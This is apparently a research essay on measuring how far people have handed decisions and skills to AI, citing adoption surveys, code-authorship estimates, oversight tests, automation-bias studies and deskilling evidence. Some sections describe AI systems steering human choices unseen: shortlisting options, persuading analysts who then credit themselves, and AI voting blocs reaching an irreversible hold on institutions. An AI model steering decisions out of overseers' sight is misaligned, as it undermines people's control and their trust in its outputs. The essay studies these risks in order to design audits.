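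The February approval rates are already out of date because Anthropic changed the default. Since 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans have used an automated check in place of human approval, unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission prompts. But the new default can greatly raise the rate of automatic approval without any user deciding to delegate more. Anyone tracking such a rate should record who set the default and mark the date of the change as a break in the series.

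### Surveys of firms that use AI

Official surveys cover a much wider population than one company's logs. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million US businesses, split into six panels that take turns answering, so about 200,000 receive the survey every two weeks. The denominator is businesses with employees, which excludes government and self-employed people without staff.

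In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of these businesses said they had used AI, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of that rise is probably real, but the Census Bureau has changed the question twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share of large firms answering yes rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent by February 2026. Since October 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the US administration's new name for AI. The national figure went from 24.6 percent just before that change to 24.2 percent just after, so the new name has had little obvious effect so far.

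The choice of denominator matters even more than the wording.

| Who counts | Period | Share using AI (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US firms with employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18 |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 |
| Individuals in the US, generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41 |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | early 2026 | 69 |
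| US firms with employees | two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25 |
| Businesses paying for AI, in data from the payments company Ramp | September 2026 | over 50 |

The first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the third comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The last row comes from the FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

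None of the figures measures how much authority AI has. A firm that uses AI to draft advertisements and a firm that lets AI choose whom to hire both count as AI users. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, although 69 percent of their firms used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* comes a little closer to measuring authority, reporting that 66 percent of firms that use AI do so only to augment tasks. But one respondent answers for each firm, and the paper also finds that workers use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it.

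### How much code AI writes

Software has more estimates of AI's share of output than any other field. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google gave this figure in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Engineers had to approve the code. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Google's figure covers a single leading company, and Sonar's relies on respondents' guesses and includes code that AI only helped write.

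Researchers can check public code directly for AI use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to over 80 million contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It estimated that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1 percent of the functions American developers contributed in the programming language Python. Later studies mostly look for traces left by AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable use of AI in 17 percent of proposed changes to public repositories connected with AI research by the second quarter of 2026, up from none in early 2024.

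That 17 percent is a minimum, perhaps a very low one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and identified 850,157 changes involving Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Only 3.3 percent of them came from the tool's own account, yet many adoption studies look only for such accounts. A rising share of traceable changes could therefore mean that AI is writing more code or that AI tools are labelling more of it. Public repositories also exclude the private code that companies rely on.

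People can specify exactly what a program should do and leave AI to write every line, so even a perfect figure for AI-written code would not measure the share of decisions delegated to AI. But as AI produces more, people have less chance to notice the choices it makes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic builds these agents, so its figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary firms delegate today, though they may be a better guide to how much those firms will delegate in the future.

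### Inventories of AI in government

Government inventories of AI use cover decisions that citizens have a particular interest in controlling. US federal agencies publish theirs annually, and the number of entries more than doubled between the 2023 and 2024 editions, to over 1,700. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting.

The denominator problem is worse here than in the surveys because an inventory has no denominator. A tool that sorts a hundred emails a year and a system that screens every tax return each add one entry. If an agency merged ten small systems into one that settled twice as many cases, its count would fall by nine. The inventories also leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, officials' undisclosed use of chatbots, and state and local governments, which administer many benefits.

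Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is better designed for this purpose because it asks public bodies to describe how often they use each tool and what part people play in the decision. If every entry in an inventory had to give the number of cases per year, the number that officials handled without AI, and the degree of delegation, researchers could calculate the share of decisions delegated to AI in each service covered.

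### Why the figures don't add up to a national share

Calculating a national share would require the weight of every decision and the degree to which it was delegated, including decisions people make without AI. Usage logs don't record those. A million logged decisions settled by AI would be 50 percent of the total if people settled another million by themselves, but 1 percent if they settled 99 million.

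Surveys include firms that don't use AI, but they record only whether a firm uses AI, not what it lets AI decide. Inventories list AI systems but not how many decisions each one makes. Combining the sources doesn't fill these gaps. For example, multiplying the 25 percent of US firms that use AI by the 75 percent of new code that AI writes at Google gives 19 percent, but the result is meaningless because the first figure is a share of firms and the second is a share of one company's code.

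### A sample that a regulator could take

A regulator could estimate the delegated share for one kind of decision. Mortgage lending is a good candidate because lenders already record every application, its outcome and the amount, and many lenders in the United States must report this information to the government. The number of applications decided would be the denominator, and the loan amounts could be used to weight the decisions.

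The regulator would define the decision as approving or refusing an application. It would draw 100 lenders, each with a chance of selection proportional to the total amount people applied to borrow from it. From each lender it would draw 40 applications, again in proportion to their size. Every dollar applied for would then have the same chance of selection, so the plain average of the degrees of delegation in the sample would estimate the money-weighted share.

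For each application, a reviewer would use the lender's system logs to reconstruct what the AI system produced, who saw it, and whether a person had to act before the outcome took effect. A second reviewer would independently grade one file in ten to check that reviewers apply the scale the same way. The regulator would also ask each lender to list every change to its lending rules in the past year and who or what proposed it.

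Taking 200 files from each of 20 lenders would also give 4,000 and might be cheaper, but the regulator would learn much less, because files from one lender go through the same process. The formula for models with correlated errors applies here too. If the correlation between files from the same lender is 0.5, either 40 or 200 files from one lender provide about as much information as two independent files. If AI settled about half the lending, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points with 20 lenders, compared with 7 points with 100.

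Reviewers would also need a rule for whether older technology counts as AI. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, and counting those could make the delegated share very high. The regulator could publish the share with and without these scores, and keep both definitions fixed in later rounds. Neither version would include people who never applied because an AI system had not shown them an offer.

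The work would be affordable. If each file takes 45 minutes, grading 4,000 files and regrading 400 takes 3,300 hours, or about two person-years. Allowing three days to arrange access at each lender adds another one and a half person-years. At $150,000 per person-year, the total cost is roughly $530,000. The first results might take 12 to 18 months. These are rough guesses that a pilot at five lenders could improve.

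Access would be harder to secure than money. Reviewers would need confidential customer files, logs that show what the loan officer saw, and often the cooperation of the company that supplied the AI system. An academic team would have to rely on lenders to volunteer. If lenders accounting for 40 percent of lending refused, and AI decided 70 percent of lending at the others, the true share could be anywhere from 42 to 82 percent, even before sampling error. The study therefore needs a regulator that can demand the files.

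## Test whether human approval still decides anything

A loan file can show that an officer approved an AI system's recommendation, but not whether she would ever have refused one. Her approval may be a formality because the rules let others decide without her, or because she has stopped reading the files. An auditor can find the first problem by studying the rules, but needs an experiment to find the second.

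### Who has to agree

Moon and Boudreaux's formal model, built at RAND, deals with the rules. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers, human or AI, whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The model's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are human.

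In this model, people can lose agency in three ways. Organisations can remove people from decision-making roles, organisations can give AI systems decision-making power, or AI systems can come to shape which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose three officials decide by majority whether to license a chemical plant. Any two can decide the outcome, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. The table shows what happens when AI systems join the committee or replace its members.

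| Who votes | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AI | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 4 AI | 4 | 35 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With two AI votes, the officials can win without AI support only if all three agree. With four, they need at least one AI vote, and the AI systems can win alone. In the last row, AI systems have replaced two of the officials. The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same as in the first row, so the change shows only in who belongs to them.

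Counting coalitions also treats every vote as independent, which overstates human influence if the AI votes come from copies of one model. Suppose a committee has three officials and two AI systems that always agree, and each official votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. The AI systems lose only when all three officials oppose them, so they win seven times in eight, even though they can't form a majority on their own.

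The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux gave RAND practical reasons why people might be unable to reverse it. AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back, and removing them from every institution that relied on them would be costly and complex. But the end state is not specific to AI, since a human dictator is also a single minimal coalition, as are three officials who can act only unanimously. A falling number of minimal coalitions is therefore a sign that power is concentrating, but an auditor has to check who is in them to know whether people are losing power to AI.

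Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. The exact wording would matter a lot. The committee with two AI votes would satisfy a rule that every minimal coalition include a human, but not a rule that every minimal coalition have a human majority, because three of its ten minimal coalitions consist of one official and both AI systems.

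### Controlling a vote without having one

Now suppose the three officials hold every vote and have to choose one of ten flood defence plans, but an AI system first narrows the ten to three. The coalition figures are the same as in the first row of the table, so people appear to be fully in control.

If an AI system chooses which three of ten plans to put to a group of officials, and it knows that they all rank the plans in the same order, it can get any of their top eight chosen by offering it alongside two they like less. The officials could vote unanimously for their eighth choice, and the records would show no disagreement with the AI system. Even if the system drew the three plans at random, it would leave out the officials' favourite seven times in ten.

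An agency could test for this by taking a random sample of decisions and hiding the AI system's shortlist until staff had written their own. If the officials often chose a plan that was only on the staff's list, the AI system had been leaving out options that people wanted. Boudreaux does something similar in his own work, writing down his ideas before asking a model anything because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The test would become less informative if staff learned to think of the same options as the AI system, so it would be better to start early.

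### What an override rate can show

An official who can reject any AI recommendation has formal power over the decision, even if she never reads the files. To tell whether people use this power, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often they override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI system has authority over. The override rate is probably the easiest to collect because many systems already log it.

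It is also very hard to interpret. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that people catch, and f is the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake, then

Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the AI system in one office is wrong 2 percent of the time and officials catch every error. In another office, the system is wrong 20 percent of the time and officials catch a tenth of the errors. If officials in both offices accept every correct recommendation, both offices have an override rate of 2 percent. But in the second office, 18 percent of all decisions are uncaught errors.

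A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since the AI system could be getting better or people could be paying less attention. A high rate could mean that officials are careful, that the AI system is bad, or that officials don't trust it even when it is right. The rate is informative only if someone finds out c and f separately.

### Plant cases that reviewers ought to reject

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes measuring c by sending human overseers examples that they should flag and checking whether they do. Airport security already does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

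Suppose an agency plants 60 bad recommendations among its real cases and reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 63 to 84 percent. Sixty planted cases are enough to rule out pure rubber-stamping, but too few to detect a moderate decline. If reviewers caught only 36 of 60 the next year, the 15-point fall could still be due to chance. With 240 planted cases in each round, the same fall would be clear.

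The agency should also plant some recommendations that it knows are correct, to measure f. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If reviewers wrongly reject 2 percent of the correct ones, and they override 5 percent of real recommendations, the formula can be turned round to estimate how often the AI system is wrong:

e = (override rate − f) / (c − f) = (5 − 2) / (75 − 2) = about 4 percent

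Reviewers miss a quarter of those errors, so about 1 percent of all decisions are uncaught errors. The figure could be between 0.6 and 1.8 percent, counting only the uncertainty in the catch rate.

Reviewers shouldn't know which cases contain planted errors, and those cases should be rare, because people look harder when they expect errors. If one case in 50 is planted and ten reviewers each handle 20 a day, it takes 15 working days to get through 60 planted cases. Someone also has to stop the planted cases from taking effect when reviewers approve them. The hardest part is making the planted errors as difficult to catch as real ones. An agency can only plant errors it has thought of, and the errors that get past everyone are often ones nobody thought of, so the catch rate probably overstates how well reviewers catch real errors.

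### Whether officials defer to AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. A test that plants bad recommendations can distinguish this bias from ordinary carelessness if it labels half of them as coming from an AI and half as coming from a human.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Education experts reviewed identical student work alongside a deliberately wrong score, which they could revise. When the score was too harsh, their revised marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as AI's than if it was labelled as a colleague's. So if experts who thought a colleague had set the score were 10 points off, those who thought AI had set it were about 12 points off. The bias is real but modest, and most of the error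 would have occurred without the AI label.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Many offices may have built this extra effort into their software by asking for one click to approve a recommendation and a written explanation to reject it.

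Laboratory results may not carry over to officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three other studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest.

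Training or selection may also make a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy were much less likely than the general public to change their answers after receiving advice. They responded more to how confident the advice was than to whether it came from an AI system or a person.

Some officials hardly defer to algorithms at all. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match an algorithm's risk scores. They justified this by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and ignored context. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be unemployed, hoping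 they would spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. These caseworkers did change their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the intended way.

The most direct way to test whether someone's judgement matters is to take it away at random and see what changes. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) did this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where some analysts received lists of cases from their managers and others from an algorithm. Replacing the managers reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points because managers had been matching complex cases to experienced analysts, according to the trial's registry entry. If nothing had changed, the managers' discretion would have looked like a formality, at least for punctuality.

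This evidence is too mixed to show whether officials generally rubber-stamp AI decisions. Much of it concerns simple scores and predictions, whereas a current AI agent can also produce arguments for its recommendations. An agency that wants to know how its own staff respond to its own system will have to test them.

### When neither answer is wrong

Planted cases work only where there is a right answer. Many important decisions are judgement calls with several defensible answers, and an AI system could influence these a lot without making an error for a reviewer to catch.

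Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found a way round this. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and then recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

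Participants agreed with the agent 86 percent of the time. If it had no influence, they would have agreed about half the time. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The participants mostly didn't report this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An audit that relied on people's own accounts of who made the decision would have overstated the role of human judgement.

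It seems fine for a single analyst to be persuaded by a model's good argument, since they might just as easily have listened to a colleague. It is less reassuring when thousands of analysts use the same model, because its copies mostly lean the same way, unlike a mix of colleagues. The fifty people in the trial may also have been less careful than officials whose names go on the report. A government could find out by running the coin-flip test on its own analysts, using practice cases or past decisions so that no real policy depended on the coin.

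### Approval in private life

Individuals approve AI output as well, whenever they send a message that an AI system wrote for them. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations and graded the relevant ones, from none to severe, for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- Reality distortion, where the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for example because the AI confirms that the government is plotting against them.
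- Value judgement distortion, where the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as how to end a relationship.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent), and each of the other two occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using Claude, so anyone tracking it should report each subject separately.

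The study mostly measured potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user values. But about 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and 0.018 percent showed signs that they had acted against their own values. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

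The upward trend mentioned earlier comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People were discussing more high-risk subjects, but the rate of disempowering conversations also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject can't fully explain the trend. Part of the rise could also come from what users chose to rate. For instance, if models made fewer plain mistakes, users would have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, and disempowering ones would have made up more of the sample without becoming more common.

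The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation in isolation. In a validation test, over 95 percent of the AI grades were within one level of a human's grade, but even small errors can badly distort an estimate of something this rare. If the grader wrongly called just one harmless conversation in 2,000 severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent.

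The study also defines disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they are able to do, so someone who could easily have written an honest letter but let Claude misrepresent them counts as disempowered even though they retained the choice. Still, the researchers published their prompts, so other AI companies could run the same test on their own users every quarter. Nobody outside these companies can currently run it on those users.

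### When people see the error and approve it anyway

A commenter on the LessWrong post that proposed planted cases objected that such cases mostly catch expected, easily defined failures. The commenter argued that they miss institutional reasons for inaction, such as fear of liability, and organisations that identify a problem correctly but respond too slowly.

This is a serious objection, because approving a bad recommendation can be sensible for an official. Suppose her agency would blame her for wrongly overriding the AI system, but would mostly blame the system if she wrongly approved its advice. If the first mistake harms her ten times as much as the second, she does best to approve unless she is more than 91 percent sure that the system is wrong. Training her to spot errors wouldn't help much, because she may already be spotting them.

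Planted cases can test part of this if the agency follows each one to the end. Suppose reviewers privately notice 45 of 60 planted errors and formally reject 30, and managers stop 18 before they would have taken effect. The agency's catch rate is 30 percent, even though reviewers noticed 75 percent of the errors. An outside researcher could find out how many they noticed by asking them in confidence, at the end of the day, which cases had seemed wrong. A large gap between errors noticed and errors rejected suggests that the agency should change who gets the blame, while a large gap between errors rejected and errors stopped suggests that it should get managers to act faster.

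This works for routine cases, but no agency can run a secret drill that switches off a system hospitals depend on. For decisions that large, the best available evidence comes from real incidents: when someone first reported the problem, who had the authority to act, and how many days passed before they acted.

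## Test whether people can still work without AI

Suppose an official spots a bad recommendation, her managers back her, and the agency switches the AI system off that afternoon. Someone still has to do its work the next morning. Three numbers describe how well that would go:

- the level, which is performance without AI as a share of performance before the agency adopted it
- the delay, which is how long people take to reach that level after the AI stops
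- the endurance, which is how long they can keep it up without extra staff or overtime

An agency that can work at 90 percent of its old level without AI is still in trouble if it takes three months to reach that level, or if it reaches it in an hour but fails after a week.

### Lost skill and lost help

Suppose an unemployment office had 100 caseworkers before it adopted AI, and each settled 10 claims a day. It now has 60, who each settle 25 a day with AI's help. One day the AI system fails, and they settle 8 each.

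Without AI, caseworkers settle an average of 8 claims a day, 68 percent fewer than the 25 they settled with it the day before. Most of that drop comes from losing the AI's help. Caseworkers who had kept all their old skill would have settled 10, which is still 60 percent fewer, so only the difference between 10 and 8 is due to lost skill. If a better AI system had raised assisted output to 40 claims a day, the same 8 would be an 80 percent drop, even though the caseworkers would be no less skilled.

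Lost skill should therefore be judged against the period before AI. But one ratio isn't enough, because the office also let 40 caseworkers go and now receives 1,500 claims a day.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result (percent) | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One caseworker, now and before AI | 8 / 10 | 80 | Skill |
| Whole office, now and before AI | 480 / 1,000 | 48 | Skill and staffing |
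| Whole office against today's claims | 480 / 1,500 | 32 | Whether the office could cope |

The last row matters because an office can keep all its skills and still be unable to give up AI if it has promised the public more work than its staff can do without it. The first two rows need a baseline, which is much easier to record before the office adopts AI than to reconstruct from old files.

### Mixed evidence from colonoscopy

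The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Doctors judge its quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether doctors could use the AI, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

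In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without it. Their unassisted rate had fallen to 79 percent of its earlier level. Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that AI adds about 3 points and that doctors without it work at 89 percent of the assisted level. A comparison with AI-assisted work can therefore hide a loss of skill as easily as it can exaggerate one.

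It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched faster, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on search times. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

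In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task may practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating.

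A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among doctors after they stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors ended about where they had started.

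The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a small gain. They also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues tested them after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If both results are right, the loss may fade once people stop using AI, and so belongs under delay more than level. A clinic could check by tracking its detection rate week by week after switching the AI off.

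Other studies are even more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study at one centre in which doctors' detection without AI never declined and the doctors who were best at it improved. However, the study team included developers of the AI system, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that AI-assisted training improved trainees' later work, but they studied only six endoscopists. Experienced doctors who use AI for a few months probably lose little skill that they can't regain, though the evidence for this comes from a few dozen people using a tool that only flags possible abnormalities.

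### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors learned to search long before they had AI. Their successors might never learn, in which case waiting would not give them the skill.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. People who handed all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups had four and seven members,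 and people chose how to use the assistant, so this difference is only suggestive.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in high-school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, they let some students practise with GPT-4 and then took it away for an exam. The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better in practice than students who never had AI, but 17 percent worse in the exam. A version of the AI tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers removed most of the harm.

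Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how people perform without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some adults an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and removed it without warning before the last three. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which had 585 participants after exclusions, people who had lost the assistant solved 71 percent of those three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who never had it. A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. The people who lost the assistant had probably had less practice, or less patience once the easy answers stopped, and they weren't paid for correct answers. An organisation that measured performance in the first hour without AI might see the same dip and mistake it for lost skill.

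The largest losses come from a county in central China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, tracked 26,811 secondary students for up to 30 months as most of them began using AI. Homework scores rose by 18 percent and monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores in the college and high-school entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 percent, and the full loss took about two years to appear. A one-term trial would have missed much of that loss. But students decided when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school. The loss in the monthly exams, 1.4 standard deviations, is also very large for an educational study, though averaging several subjects inflates that figure.

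AI can also leave people better at working without it. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged teachers to design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or a term later (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.59). Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). Students who could use an ordinary chatbot scored 7.2 points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI.

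Part of the disagreement seems to come from what people asked the AI to do.

| Study | AI users who mostly had it do the work (percent) | Later result without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor and Reyes | 9, plus 27 who mixed this with other uses | 3.9 points higher after a week |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 61 | 6 points lower immediately |
| Strömberg and colleagues | 81 | 20 percent lower within six months |

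Three studies with different definitions can't establish a rule, but the pattern also appears within each study. In the Chinese study, for example, AI users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little. Contractor and Reyes also fixed the study time, so students couldn't use AI to finish early and leave. Employees who finish early with AI can usually leave, or their managers give them more work.

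Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and co-authors in which an AI drafting assistant helped senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, do better work later without AI.

An employer can't see any of this in its usage statistics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption are far better at capturing how people use the skills they already have than how they form new ones. An employer can only find out whether recruits are learning the job by testing them without AI. Recruits have no earlier results of their own to compare against, so the employer has to compare them with recruits who reached the same stage before AI, or with a group that trains without it.

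### When the machine hands back control

Pilots have relied on automation for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes a senior pilot who called younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the computer-drawn course on their displays, because they lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

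The most famous case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that investigators listed the lack of any training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. That finding describes a skill the airline had never taught, though people often cite the crash as an example of lost skill. The crash also shows why delay needs its own measure, since even pilots who needed only an hour's practice to recover would not have had time for it.

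Aviation responded to automation by making pilots practise flying manually. The airlines' trade association warns that continuous use of automation doesn't strengthen manual skills and could weaken them. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US aviation regulator has issued several alerts and circulars telling pilots to maintain their manual flying skills. Few other industries have anything similar.

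Accidents are a poor basis for estimating how often people can take over when automation fails, because smooth takeovers rarely make the news. Outages of AI services could be more informative, since they affect well-prepared and badly prepared organisations alike. For each outage, an organisation would record how much work people finished each hour and how many errors they made, along with the same figures for the same hours in ordinary weeks.

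Suppose a call centre usually resolves 300 cases between nine and noon. During a morning AI outage it resolves 120, and in the afternoon, with AI back, it resolves 150 more than usual. The morning's output was 40 percent of normal, but this may not reflect how well staff work without AI, because they may have put off the hard cases and some may have opened a rival chatbot on their phones. Short outages mostly measure whether work can wait, and they don't show how long staff could keep working without AI.

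Hospitals go through something similar when their electronic record systems fail and staff switch to paper. These outages can show whether the paper forms exist and whether anyone knows how to use them. They are weaker evidence about whether people can work without AI, because a doctor without records loses the patient's history along with any automated advice, and would be slower even if she had never used AI.

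### What an institution needs besides skilled people

A pilot whose automation fails can rely mostly on her own skill, but an office that loses its AI also needs a supply of new staff, written procedures, and older systems that still run. The scarcest of these limits how much work the office can do. If the unemployment office's old software can take only 300 claims a day, the office will settle 300, even though its caseworkers could handle 480.

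The office can count the staff who have done the whole job without AI in the past year and the recruits who have passed a test without it. It can also record when someone last used the procedures and the old software to finish a real case. A manual that nobody has followed since the office adopted AI may well refer to forms and passwords that no longer exist.

Average skill can be misleading. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population whose members switch between working with AI and working alone, and whose skills fade while they use AI. In the model, two populations with the same level of adoption and the same average skill can have different outcomes, with one returning to independent work and the other adopting AI completely, depending on whether the skilled people are still working without AI. The result is theoretical and doesn't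 show how fast this happens in a real profession, but it is a reason to measure how many people have recently worked without AI, as well as average test scores.

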